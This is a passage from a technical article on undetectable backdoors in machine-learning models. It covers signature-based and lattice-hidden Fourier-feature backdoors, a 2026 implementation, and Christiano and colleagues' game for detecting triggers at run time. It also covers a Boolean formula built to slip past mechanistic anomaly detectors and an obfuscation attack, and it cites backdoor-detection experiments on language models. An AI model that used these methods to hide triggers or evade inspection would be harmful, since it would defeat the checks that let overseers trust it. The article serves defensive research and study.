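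The classifiers h and h̃ differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To notice a difference, a black-box tester would have to submit such an input, which would mean forging a signature. Even a tester who reads all of h̃ can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from h.

The firm uses its secret signing key to make triggers, while the verification key in the model can only recognise them. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, the notes of an MIT lecture, point out that someone with the weights could inspect the verification circuit. She would know at once that the classifier has a backdoor. She could also detect triggers at run time by running the same check on each incoming application, with practically no false alarms because ordinary applications don't contain valid signatures. But she couldn't produce a trigger. The reader who found the comparison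 g(x) = h in the small program was in much the same position, except that one leaked trigger revealed that program's whole secret. Here the triggers contain signatures, and even a thousand leaked ones don't help anyone forge another.

The proof of non-replicability uses the fact that anyone can generate a fresh pair of keys. Suppose an outsider who sees activated inputs can produce a new adversarial pair. A second outsider, who sees none, can then do the same. She replaces the verification key in h̃ with one whose signing key she knows, then runs the first outsider's method on the altered classifier, generating the activated inputs it needs herself. The resulting pair can't rely on a new signature, since that would be a forgery. It must therefore exploit some weakness of the original classifier, so it works on the real h̃ too.

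A bank that knows which input coordinates the classifier checks for signatures can disable the backdoor by overwriting those coordinates with random bits, as Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also note. Retraining is less reliable because gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the errors. The signature check always gives the same answer on ordinary inputs, so small changes to its weights typically don't affect the output, and gradient descent then leaves those weights unchanged.

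Goldwasser and colleagues prove a more general result, that any network can be made immune to gradient descent. The firm puts three copies side by side and lets the majority decide. A small change to any one weight affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same, every gradient is zero, and retraining changes nothing at all. (Three identical copies would of course look odd to anyone reading the weights.)

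Goldwasser and colleagues judged that the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation was too weak to hide the signature check from someone reading the code. The argument that hid the comparison g(x) = h relied on Boyle and colleagues' result for programs that differ on only a few inputs. Here every choice of w and y has a valid signature, so the classifiers h and h̃ differ on exponentially many inputs. An honest Train also doesn't normally return obfuscated code, so the obfuscation itself would be suspicious.

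### Hiding the key in random weights

To fool a white-box defender, the firm needs a part of the model that is supposed to look random. *Random Fourier features*, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, has one. It uses a network with a single hidden layer of m units, called features. Feature i computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The entries of gᵢ are independent draws from the standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1), and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training never touches either of them. It only chooses the output weights wᵢ, and the classifier returns the sign of the score Σ wᵢφᵢ(x).

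The firm's key is a vector s. The firm draws each gᵢ from a doctored distribution in which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5. It then follows the honest procedure exactly, on the data the bank supplied. Activate adds the key to the input, so x′ = x + s.

To see why this works, write ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ = k + ½ for a whole number k. Then

φᵢ(x + s) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2π⟨gᵢ, s⟩)
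= cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ) + 2πk + π)
= −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) = −φᵢ(x).

The k full turns leave the feature unchanged, and the extra half turn reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ = 0.1, the feature is cos 36° = 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ = 3.5, adding the key gives 3.6, which is three full turns and 216°, and cos 216° = −0.81. k can differ between features, but every feature changes sign, so the score does too, whatever output weights training produced.

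In the actual construction, ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is within τ of a half-integer, so each feature is within 2πτ of its exact negative. If the squares of the output weights add up to 1, the score is off by at most 2πτ√m. The answer still flips as long as the original score was further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that scores on valid inputs are not extremely close to zero, and the firm can make τ as small an inverse power of the key's dimension as it needs.

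### Continuous Learning With Errors

The doctored distribution comes from Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, who adapted the learning-with-errors problem from whole numbers modulo p to real numbers. In their *Continuous Learning With Errors* (CLWE), u is a secret direction, a vector of length 1 with n coordinates. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector y and the number

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + a small error, modulo 1.

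"Modulo 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to distinguish these samples from ones in which z is a random number between 0 and 1.

The next step keeps only those vectors y for which z is close to 0, and discards z. The remaining vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to u, about 1/γ apart, and look like ordinary Gaussian vectors in every other direction. Cryptographers call them *Gaussian pancakes*. Goldwasser and colleagues instead keep the vectors for which z is close to ½ and take s = γu as the key, which puts each ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ near a half-integer. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe the variant with whole numbers, where adding the key leaves every feature, and hence the classifier's answer, unchanged.

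Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least 2√n and the errors aren't too small, an efficient method for recognising the pancakes would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and one such problem is to estimate the length of its shortest nonzero vector. Later, *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) derived the same hardness from the hardness of ordinary learning with errors. An efficient method for recognising these weights would therefore also solve problems on which much of modern cryptography depends. The errors are essential because without them a known lattice algorithm finds u efficiently.

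A key that changed every coordinate would be easy to notice, so the firm builds the pancakes in only d dimensions. It assigns these dimensions to d randomly chosen coordinates of a longer input and fills the other entries of each gᵢ with ordinary Gaussian numbers. With 10,000 coordinates, for instance, it could use a key that changes 100 of them and has length 2√100 = 20. The theorem allows d to be any fixed root of the input's dimension.

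The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the lattice problems are hard. Suppose an efficient test could tell backdoored networks from honest ones. Someone given a batch of vectors, drawn from either the Gaussian or the pancake distribution, could then use them as the hidden layer, train the output weights in the usual way, and run the test on the resulting network to learn which distribution the vectors came from. No efficient method can do this if the lattice problems are hard, so no such test exists.

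The firm has tampered only with the random numbers, so a proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data wouldn't reassure the bank unless the proof also covered where the randomness came from.

### What someone with the key can test

A defender who obtains s can compute ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for every feature and look at the fractional parts. In a backdoored network, they all cluster tightly around ½. In an honest network, gᵢ is independent of s, so ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2√d, wide enough that the fractional part is nearly uniform between 0 and 1.

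The chance that one honest feature lands within 0.05 of ½ is therefore 0.1. The features are independent, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.1¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If τ is below 0.05, a backdoored network essentially always passes, so the test's advantage is practically 1. With only ten features, the false-alarm rate would be one in ten billion.

This is static detection, and it requires the weights. A key-holder with only black-box access could instead add s to some ordinary inputs and check whether every answer flips. On an honestly trained network, a shift this long should flip only about half of the answers.

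Detecting triggers at run time is less clear-cut than it was with signatures. Since h̃(x + s) = −h̃(x) for practically every x, triggers don't occupy a separate region of the input space. The input x + s is a trigger relative to x, but x is also a trigger relative to x − s. Someone with the key can subtract s from a submitted application and check whether the result looks more like a real customer's. How well this works depends on what real applications look like.

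The defender can recover the key s without stealing it if she gets one application as it was before and after "cleaning" and subtracts one version from the other. She can then run the projection test and make triggers for every other application. This backdoor is therefore fully replicable, while the signature backdoor is not replicable but is easy to see in the weights. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

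### Why the weights look honest without the key

Existing defences against backdoors include *spectral* methods, which look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies unusually much or little. They compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and examine its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the vectors' main directions.

A method that looks for unusual variance can find almost no trace of the pancakes. Along the key's direction, the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but they lie in evenly spaced layers. For d = 10, the layers are only about 0.16 apart, so close together that the variance differs from that of the full bell curve by less than 10⁻³³⁹. By comparison, chance alone moves the measured variance by about 4% in a network with 1,200 features.

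More data would eventually reveal the difference. Bruna and colleagues show that computing the covariance matrix solves CLWE in time that grows like exp(γ²). With γ = 2√d, that is exp(4d), so the attack takes exponential time. The attack also explains why their theorem needs γ to be large. A smaller γ would put the layers further apart, and the covariance matrix would then reveal them in less time.

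Approaching the key gradually doesn't help a defender much either. For d = 10, if a guess has the right length but points 5 degrees away from s, the error shifts each projection by about half a unit at random. The fractional parts then spread out almost evenly, practically as they would for a blind guess.

None of this proves that every efficient method must fail. That claim depends on the lattice assumption. But Bruna and colleagues also proved, without any such assumption, that methods relying only on averages over the data need more than polynomial resources. The key is still buried in the weights, in the sense used earlier, because the layers point in only one direction. A defender with unlimited time could find it by running the projection test on one candidate after another.

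### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier averages m such units with random Gaussian weights and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. The key is a direction ν with few nonzero coordinates, and the firm draws the weights with variance 1 + θ along ν instead of 1. Adding λν, a multiple of the key, to an input makes the units' inputs vary more. This raises the average and turns a "no" into a "yes", but it never turns a "yes" into a "no".

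Finding ν is the *sparse PCA* problem, which is hard if it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Someone with the key can project the weights on ν and measure the variance. With θ = 0.5 and 1,000 units, the variance is about 1.5 for a backdoored network, while an honest network gives 1 with a typical error of 0.045. Without the key, the spike is easy to miss because the eigenvalues of an honest network's covariance matrix already range from near 0 to about 4 when there are as many units as coordinates.

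The key's effect is modest, though. Adding any typical vector of length λ to an input of length 1 raises the variance of the units' inputs to about 1 + λ², even in an honest network. Adding the key instead raises it only to about 1 + (1 + θ)λ². Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise this version. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), a later attempt to hide sparse secrets in weights, adapts their definition by comparing backdoored classifiers with a chosen collection of clean ones. These clean classifiers need not be what any particular training procedure would produce.

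### What the Fourier key is worth

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the Fourier backdoor, though undetectable, is of little use to the firm because outsiders can do without the key. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. They measure a backdoor's *strength* by comparing the adversarial examples its key gives with the best that an outsider can efficiently find. A strength above 1 means that the key provides extra power. The Fourier backdoor's strength is below 1, so someone without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the firm can with it.

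The cosines explain how this could happen, though Christ and Gunn's argument may be different. Suppose an outsider moves an input x by a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Then ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ changes by a random amount of about 1, so the angle inside each cosine typically changes by about a full turn, and the feature's new value has almost nothing to do with its old one. Over many such moves, the score averages almost zero, so some scores are positive and others negative. The outsider can therefore keep trying random moves until the answer flips. Changing a single coordinate by a few different amounts of this size would have the same effect on the features. By comparison, the firm's key in the example with 10,000 coordinates changes 100 of them and is 20 times as long as one of these moves.

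The firm still has one advantage, because its change works on the first try and the same change works on every application. That may matter if the bank sees each attempt. But Goldwasser and colleagues had stressed that their backdoors need much smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do, and for this network the backdoor seems to need larger ones.

The observation also affects what the paper implies about certifying robustness. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that if some training procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for it would yield classifiers that look just as robust but have an adversarial example near every input, so no efficient certifier could be trusted. This argument still holds, and the signature construction supplies such a backdoor against any certifier with only black-box access. The Fourier construction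 doesn't supply one against white-box certifiers, because its honestly trained networks aren't robust either.

Christ and Gunn's point doesn't affect the proof of undetectability. Someone with s can still tell whether the firm chose the weights honestly, but a defender without it can't.

### The 2026 implementation

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the Fourier backdoor in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using no software more specialised than numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Their main example has 64 input coordinates, a key that changes 10 of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

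Adding the real key flipped 86.9% of the predictions. Under the theorem, it should flip all of them, and Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to their choice of τ. Their program had set τ to 0.1, the loosest value that met its other conditions, so the angle inside a cosine could differ from a half turn by as much as 36 degrees. With τ = 0.001, the key flipped 99.8% or 99.9% of predictions, depending on how they drew the weights.

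They drew the vectors in two ways. One method generates Gaussian vectors and discards those whose projection on the key is too far from a half-integer. The other uses an exact formula they derived for the pancake distribution, and discards none. On their measure of how tightly the projections cluster around half-integers, which is in effect the key-holder's test, the exact method scored 1.000 and the discarding method 0.960 at the looser setting.

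A random fake key flipped about 49% of the predictions. Collins and colleagues take the contrast with the real key as evidence that the backdoor is specific to its key rather than general instability in the classifier. The backdoor is specific to its key, but the 49% also looks like instability, which fits Christ and Gunn's observation. If fake keys succeed independently, an outsider trying them in turn would need about two attempts per input.

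To check whether a defender without the key could detect the backdoor, they ran six statistical tests. Three examined the weights, checking whether they followed a bell curve and whether the covariance matrix had unusual eigenvalues, and three compared the classifiers' outputs. None found a significant difference. They repeated tests on weights and outputs at ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 coordinates and keys that changed up to 40 of them, and again found no significant difference.

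To check that the tests weren't too weak, Collins and colleagues also compared two clean networks and again found nothing. This shows that the tests raise few false alarms, but showing that they can catch a backdoor would take a comparison with a cruder one. None of the six tests involves solving for the key either, and a lattice algorithm may well be able to recover a key with 10 coordinates. Collins and colleagues say that they didn't choose sizes at which CLWE is known to be hard. Their results are good evidence that the construction works and that anyone who can program in Python could build it, but its undetectability still rests on the proof.

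They also point out a risk to the firm that the proof doesn't cover. The firm adds the same vector s to every application it cleans, so if the bank keeps its records, the repeated offset could eventually show up in the applications, even though the classifier's weights reveal nothing.

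## When a backdoor can be detected at run time: the 2024 game

A bank that holds every weight of a Fourier classifier still can't tell whether the firm tampered with it. But the bank also sees each application as it comes in, and may be able to recognise a trigger there. Christiano and colleagues modelled this as a game between an attacker and a defender, and worked out for which kinds of function the defender can win.

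### The moves

Both players know a class F of functions, each of which maps n bits to 0 or 1. For example, F might contain all neural networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from F and a probability distribution D over inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, and the probability that it differs from f on a random input from D must be at most ε.
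4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*. The defender answers "accept" in the first case and "reject" in the second.

The defender has white-box access to the function and can draw random inputs from D. If the attacker has no valid f* to offer, the defender wins automatically. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

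The game has no separate key. The attacker's useful secret is the original function f. A defender who had f could win by evaluating it once on the current input and checking whether the function they were given returns the same answer. Without f, the defender has to estimate its answer some other way.

The trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the defender can't detect it from the input alone. This also makes the game narrower than the bank's problem, in which the firm designs its triggers by adding a signature or a secret vector to an application. In the game, the attacker has to use a randomly drawn input.

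### Why the trigger comes second

Christiano and colleagues use the class of *indicator functions* to show that the order of the first three moves matters a great deal. The function 1ₖ outputs 1 on the string k and 0 on every other string, like the small backdoored program that outputs "yes" only on k. Let D be the uniform distribution over all n-bit strings.

If the attacker could see the trigger x* before choosing f, they could take f = 1ₓ*, which outputs 1 only on x*, and let f* be the indicator of another random string. The two functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs. Whether the defender is given f or f*, they receive the indicator of a random string and an unrelated random input, so they can do no better than guess. In effect, the attacker has started with a function that already had a backdoor and removed it.

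In the real game, the attacker must choose some f = 1ₖ before x* is drawn at random. Almost certainly x* ≠ k, so f(x*) = 0 and f*(x*) must be 1. The only indicator function that outputs 1 on x* is 1ₓ*, so f* must be 1ₓ*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the current input, and loses only if x* = k, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

### VC dimension

Indicator functions are easy to defend because the attacker has few to choose from. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* measures how much choice a class of functions offers. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its functions can label those inputs in every possible way, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

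One example is the class of rules that approve a loan if the amount lies between a lower and an upper limit. For the amounts 10,000 and 20,000, there are rules that approve both, neither, or either one alone, so the class shatters this pair. It can't shatter three amounts, because no rule approves the smallest and the largest but refuses the one in between, so its VC dimension is 2. The indicator functions have VC dimension 1, since none of them equals 1 on two different inputs. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ functions, and there are at most 2ᴿ functions with descriptions of R bits, so a class of such functions has a VC dimension of at most R.

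The attacker can win if F shatters a large enough set of inputs. Suppose F shatters d inputs and D picks one of them uniformly. The attacker labels them by coin tosses to get f, then flips the label of x* to get f*, which is also in F because F contains every labelling of these inputs. The labels of f* are as random as those of f, so the defender cannot tell the two cases apart. The functions differ on only one of the d inputs, which the rules allow when ε is at least 1/d.

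### What a defender with unlimited time can do

Christiano and colleagues prove that this attack is close to the best possible. For a class of VC dimension d, the highest confidence that any defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. Their proof gives explicit constants: some defender fails with probability at most 15dε, and no defender can push the failure rate below ½(d − 1)ε until guessing becomes the better option. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. With ε = 1/1,000, the coin-tossing attack leaves the defender with a 50% chance.

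The winning strategy adapts a method from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, the attacker knows which input the learner will face and can replace a fraction η of the training examples. The learner divides the examples into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and combines the models' predictions by vote. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.1%, the attacker can replace 10 examples. The method forms 70 groups of about 143, so the attacker can corrupt at most 10 of the 70 votes. Smaller groups would reduce the share of votes the attacker can corrupt, but each model would learn less.

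The defender in the game has no training set, so she makes one from the function she received, which could be f or f*:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with the received function.
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the current input.
3. Repeat with fresh examples, r times in all.
4. Reject if most of the predictions differ from the received function's own answer on the current input. Otherwise accept.

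The defender hopes the predictions will show what f would have returned. When the defender holds f*, a vote can fail in two ways.

The examples may include an input on which f and f* disagree, so that the predictor learns from a false label. The probability of this is at most (m − 1)ε. When ε is one in a million, the proof uses 200,000 examples per vote, which keeps the probability to at most 1/5. Each vote uses fresh examples, so false labels affect the votes independently, and the chance that they affect at least a quarter of the votes becomes very small as the number of votes grows. For 2,000 votes, it is below 0.005%.

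The prediction can also be wrong when all the labels are right. A 1994 method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth keeps the average error of such predictions to at most d/m, which is 0.5% here. Repetition doesn't help much because every vote concerns the same input, and if the value of f at x* is hard to guess from its values elsewhere, most votes may be wrong. But with an average error of at most 0.5%, at most 2% of inputs can have an error rate of a quarter or more. Since x* is drawn at random rather than chosen by the attacker, the probability that it is one of these inputs is at most 2%.

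So the defender fails at most about 2% of the time when she holds f*. When she holds f, all the labels are correct, and similar reasoning shows that she fails at most 1% of the time. Averaging the two bounds gives the 1.5% in the theorem. The number of examples has to balance the two kinds of error, since more examples improve the predictions but are more likely to include a false label.

### Looking at nearby functions instead

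Christiano and colleagues also give a strategy that doesn't relearn the function. The defender picks one function h from F at random using a *Boltzmann distribution*, in which the probability of picking h falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the received function. She rejects if the two disagree on the current input.

This works because f and f* are so close together that mostly the same functions surround both. At the setting used in the proof, replacing f with f* makes any particular h at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be drawn. If functions drawn from around f get the answer at x* wrong 0.1% of the time, those drawn from around f* get it wrong at most 0.74% of the time, even though the attacker built f* to be wrong there. With a suitable starting distribution over F, the guarantee is the same as for voting except for a logarithmic factor. Christiano and colleagues think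 this approach is more promising for real backdoors, because a defender could approximate it by slightly perturbing a network's weights instead of training new networks.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested a detector of roughly this kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They sample many sets of weights near the trained ones and record how the model's loss varies on a few trusted inputs and on the current input, treating the model's original answer as correct. Losses on normal inputs tend to rise and fall together, while the loss on a trigger follows them less closely. On image classifiers with seven types of backdoor, their method averaged 0.93 on a standard effectiveness score, against 0.83 for the next best. It also worked on language models whose internal activations had been disguised to fool other detectors. These results are encouraging, but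 good scores on existing attacks can't establish as much as the theorem, which covers an attacker who knows the defender's method and designs f* around it.

### Learning in polynomial time

The voting strategy as described takes exponential time because the 1994 prediction method does. To account for realistic defenders, Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time method wins with confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below some fixed inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. ε must be limited because even a defender with unlimited time loses when it is too large.

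The natural comparison is with *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner receives inputs drawn at random from an arbitrary distribution and labelled by an unknown function from a known class. With high probability, it must produce a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of new inputs from the same distribution. The class is efficiently learnable if some learner does this in polynomial time.

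Suppose a bank approves an application exactly when certain yes-or-no conditions all hold. A learner can start with every possible condition and its opposite, and cross off any that an approved application violates. By a bound in Servedio (2025), *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, about 11,450 examples are enough to learn a rule over 100 yes-or-no attributes to within 1% error, with 99% confidence. Servedio also points out that polynomially many examples are enough for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Finding a circuit that fits those examples can still be computationally infeasible.

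Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner to make the predictions. She then takes the vote as before, with 922 votes for a confidence of 99%.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) makes a related argument about attackers who can't choose f* directly and can only influence a model through its training labels. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule this way has learned the rule from examples. Anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule, so a rule too hard to learn is also too hard to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker's key was a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key made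 the rule hard to learn.

The assumption about examples is strong, though. Kaneko's defender has a representative set of inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers, while the defender in the game has to judge the first trigger she sees.

### Defending without learning

The converse fails, at least in the *random-oracle model*, in which every program can consult the same huge table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which reads its answers from its own part of the table. No efficient learner can predict these functions on inputs it hasn't seen. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and a defender who always accepts wins.

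This defender wins only because the attacker has no legal move. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class to allow each function one exceptional input, written openly in its description. The attacker can now make x* the exception, but the defender can check whether the current input is the exception. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random table, which would give an example in the ordinary model of computation with functions that are quick to evaluate. The difficulty is that two different keys might produce very similar functions.

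*Decision trees* are a more natural example. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, goes left or right depending on the result, and outputs the answer at the leaf it reaches. If D is uniform, a defender can detect triggers by evaluating the tree once and counting how many different bits it tests. She rejects the input if this number, the depth of the leaf, is too large.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,024 leaves and the defender rejects at depth 16 or more. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 16 or more with probability at most 2⁻¹⁶. There are at most 1,024 such leaves, so a random input reaches one of them at most 1,024 × 2⁻¹⁶ ≈ 1.6% of the time. Given an honest tree and a random input, the defender therefore accepts at least 98.4% of the time.

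If the tree is backdoored, x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and a leaf at depth b in f*. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Reaching both requires at most a + b bits to have particular values, so at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs do so. If ε is below 2⁻³², then a + b must be more than 32. But x* is random relative to f, so a is at most 15 with probability at least 98.4%. In that case, b is at least 18, and the defender rejects.

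Changing a small tree's answer on very few inputs requires a deep leaf, and only rare inputs reach deep leaves. The attacker can't avoid this even if they know about the test.

Learning a tree takes far more work. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's classic algorithm, as Servedio describes it, runs in time n^O(log s) for trees with s leaves. For 100 input bits and 1,024 leaves, its bound is about 10⁴⁰ steps per example. Faster methods exist for uniform inputs. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) cites one from 2022 that takes almost polynomial time. As far as Christiano and colleagues knew, it was an open question whether random examples alone are enough to learn a tree in polynomial time. A learner who can also choose her own inputs can do it in polynomial time. A defender who holds the tree can choose inputs, so voting would work too. But even the fastest learner must evaluate the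 tree many times, while the depth test evaluates it only once.

### Detecting a trigger from the computation

Christiano and colleagues call the depth test *mechanistic* because it depends on how the function computed its output on the current input, not on its outputs for other inputs. They hope mechanistic tests will work for other classes of functions, but it's harder to know what to measure when a function has no leaves.

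Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted each detector to the models' internal activity on easy, correctly answered questions, then tested whether it could flag use of the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The score was the probability that a detector rates a random faulty case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. One detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama, and none worked across all models and tasks. The faulty rules were simple, and nobody had tried to hide them.

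An attacker can hide a backdoor from a plausible mechanistic test, even in a very small function. Thomas Read found an example in a *Boolean formula*, which combines input bits using gates such as AND and OR. The test records which combination of 0s and 1s arrives at each gate, and flags an input if any gate receives a combination that it almost never receives on random inputs.

The original formula answers 1 when the last two bits are both 1. For four bits, writing AND as multiplication and OR as ∨, this is f = x₄x₃. The obvious way to add a trigger is

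x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃,

which differs from f only on the input 1110. For n bits, the added part x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ equals 1 on only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the test would catch it. But the attacker can write the same function as

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Half the time, x₄ is 1, which reduces the first stage, (x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂, to x₂ and the whole formula to x₃, so a 1 at any stage is not unusual. When x₄ is 0, the same gates compute x₁x₂x₃. In the longer versions of this formula, random inputs still produce every combination of values at every gate at least one time in eight. Each combination that the trigger produces is therefore common, but they rarely all occur together.

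Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before testing it. For instance, multiplying out the brackets would bring back the suspicious term x₁x₂x₃. They don't have a procedure that works for every formula.

The paper's main open question is whether an efficient defence exists for polynomial-size formulas. These formulas compute the same functions as *shallow circuits*, which have polynomially many gates but a depth that grows only like log n. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that no efficient learner exists for this class if computing discrete cube roots, a number-theoretic problem, is hard. In that case, a defence would have to do something other than learn the function, and finding one would give the first natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

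Christiano and colleagues still listed the question as open in their 2025 published version, and no answer seems to have appeared since. They proved that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits of any depth if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. That proof doesn't settle the shallow case, because the attacker's f* must belong to the same class as f, so the obfuscated program would also have to be shallow.

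## The obfuscated backdoor and the test that the key makes possible

Christiano and colleagues found an attack on polynomial-size circuits that beats every efficient defender. The original function f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program that differs from f only on the trigger, where it gives the opposite answer. An efficient defender can read all the code and examine the trigger, but still do only negligibly better than a coin toss at recognising it. With the attacker's key K, she can recognise the trigger every time by running the pseudorandom function once.

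They prove that if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) exist, then the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits on n-bit inputs is not efficiently defendable.

A class is efficiently defendable only if some polynomial-time defender wins, say, 75% of games whenever f and f* disagree on a small enough share of inputs, where the limit is a fixed inverse polynomial in n. In this attack, they disagree on one input in 2ⁿ, which is below any such limit once n is large. The proof shows that every polynomial-time defender wins at most negligibly more than 50% of these games, which is a stronger result than falling short of 75%.

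### The two programs

The attack needs an honest function whose outputs look random, and some real programs compute such functions. Suppose the bank checks about half of its loan applications by hand. It gives each application a random 128-bit reference number x, and an outside firm supplies a program that reads x and outputs 0 for "check" or 1 for "let through". The firm could reasonably base these decisions on F(K, x), where F is a puncturable pseudorandom function with a one-bit output and K is its key.

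The firm then attacks as follows.

1. It picks a random n-bit key K, writes a program that computes F(K, x), and obfuscates it. The result is f.
2. An accomplice applies for a loan, and the bank assigns the application a reference number x*. This is the trigger.
3. The firm computes the honest answer b = F(K, x*) and punctures the key at x*, which gives K{x*}. It writes a new program that outputs 1 − b on x* and F(K{x*}, x) on every other x. It obfuscates this program and sends the result, f*, to the bank as an update.

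In symbols,

f = iO( x ↦ F(K, x) )

f* = iO( x ↦ F(K{x*}, x) if x ≠ x*, and 1 − b if x = x* ).

The new program contains x*, the bit 1 − b and the punctured key as constants. The punctured key gives the same outputs as K everywhere except at x*, so f* differs from f only at x*. The definition of iO covers only programs of equal size, so the firm pads the shorter program with gates that do nothing before it obfuscates either one.

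In the game, the attacker chooses f, whereas here the firm draws K at random. That makes no difference, because the attacker knows the defender's method. If the method does no better than guessing on average over all keys, it does no better than guessing on at least one key, and the attacker can choose that one.

### Why no efficient defender can tell them apart

The defender receives either f with an ordinary input x, or f* with the trigger x*. The definition of iO can't settle the matter directly, because f and f* give different answers on x*. The proof therefore brings in a third program, which nobody ever runs:

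f̃ = iO( x ↦ F(K{x*}, x) if x ≠ x*, and b if x = x* ).

This program has the same structure as f*, with the punctured key and a constant for x*, but the constant is the honest answer. The proof then moves from one of the defender's two cases to the other through a chain of pairs:

(f, x) → (f, x*) → (f̃, x*) → (f*, x*).

**From (f, x) to (f, x\*).** The program stays the same, and the trigger replaces the ordinary input. Both inputs were drawn at random from the same distribution after the firm had fixed f, so the two pairs have exactly the same distribution. Even a defender with unlimited time can't distinguish them. This step relies on the bank assigning the reference numbers. If the firm could design x\*, the trigger might look different from an ordinary number.

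**From (f, x\*) to (f̃, x\*).** The first program contains K, while the second contains K{x\*}, x\* and b. The two programs give the same output on every input, so by the definition of iO no efficient test can tell which one the firm obfuscated. Knowing x\* doesn't help the defender, because the guarantee holds even for a test that has extra information about the two programs (here, x\*).

The step from (f̃, x\*) to (f\*, x\*) changes only one bit, from b to 1 − b. The outputs now differ on x\*, so the definition of iO no longer applies. The change stays hidden because F(K, x\*) is unpredictable to anyone who has only the punctured key.

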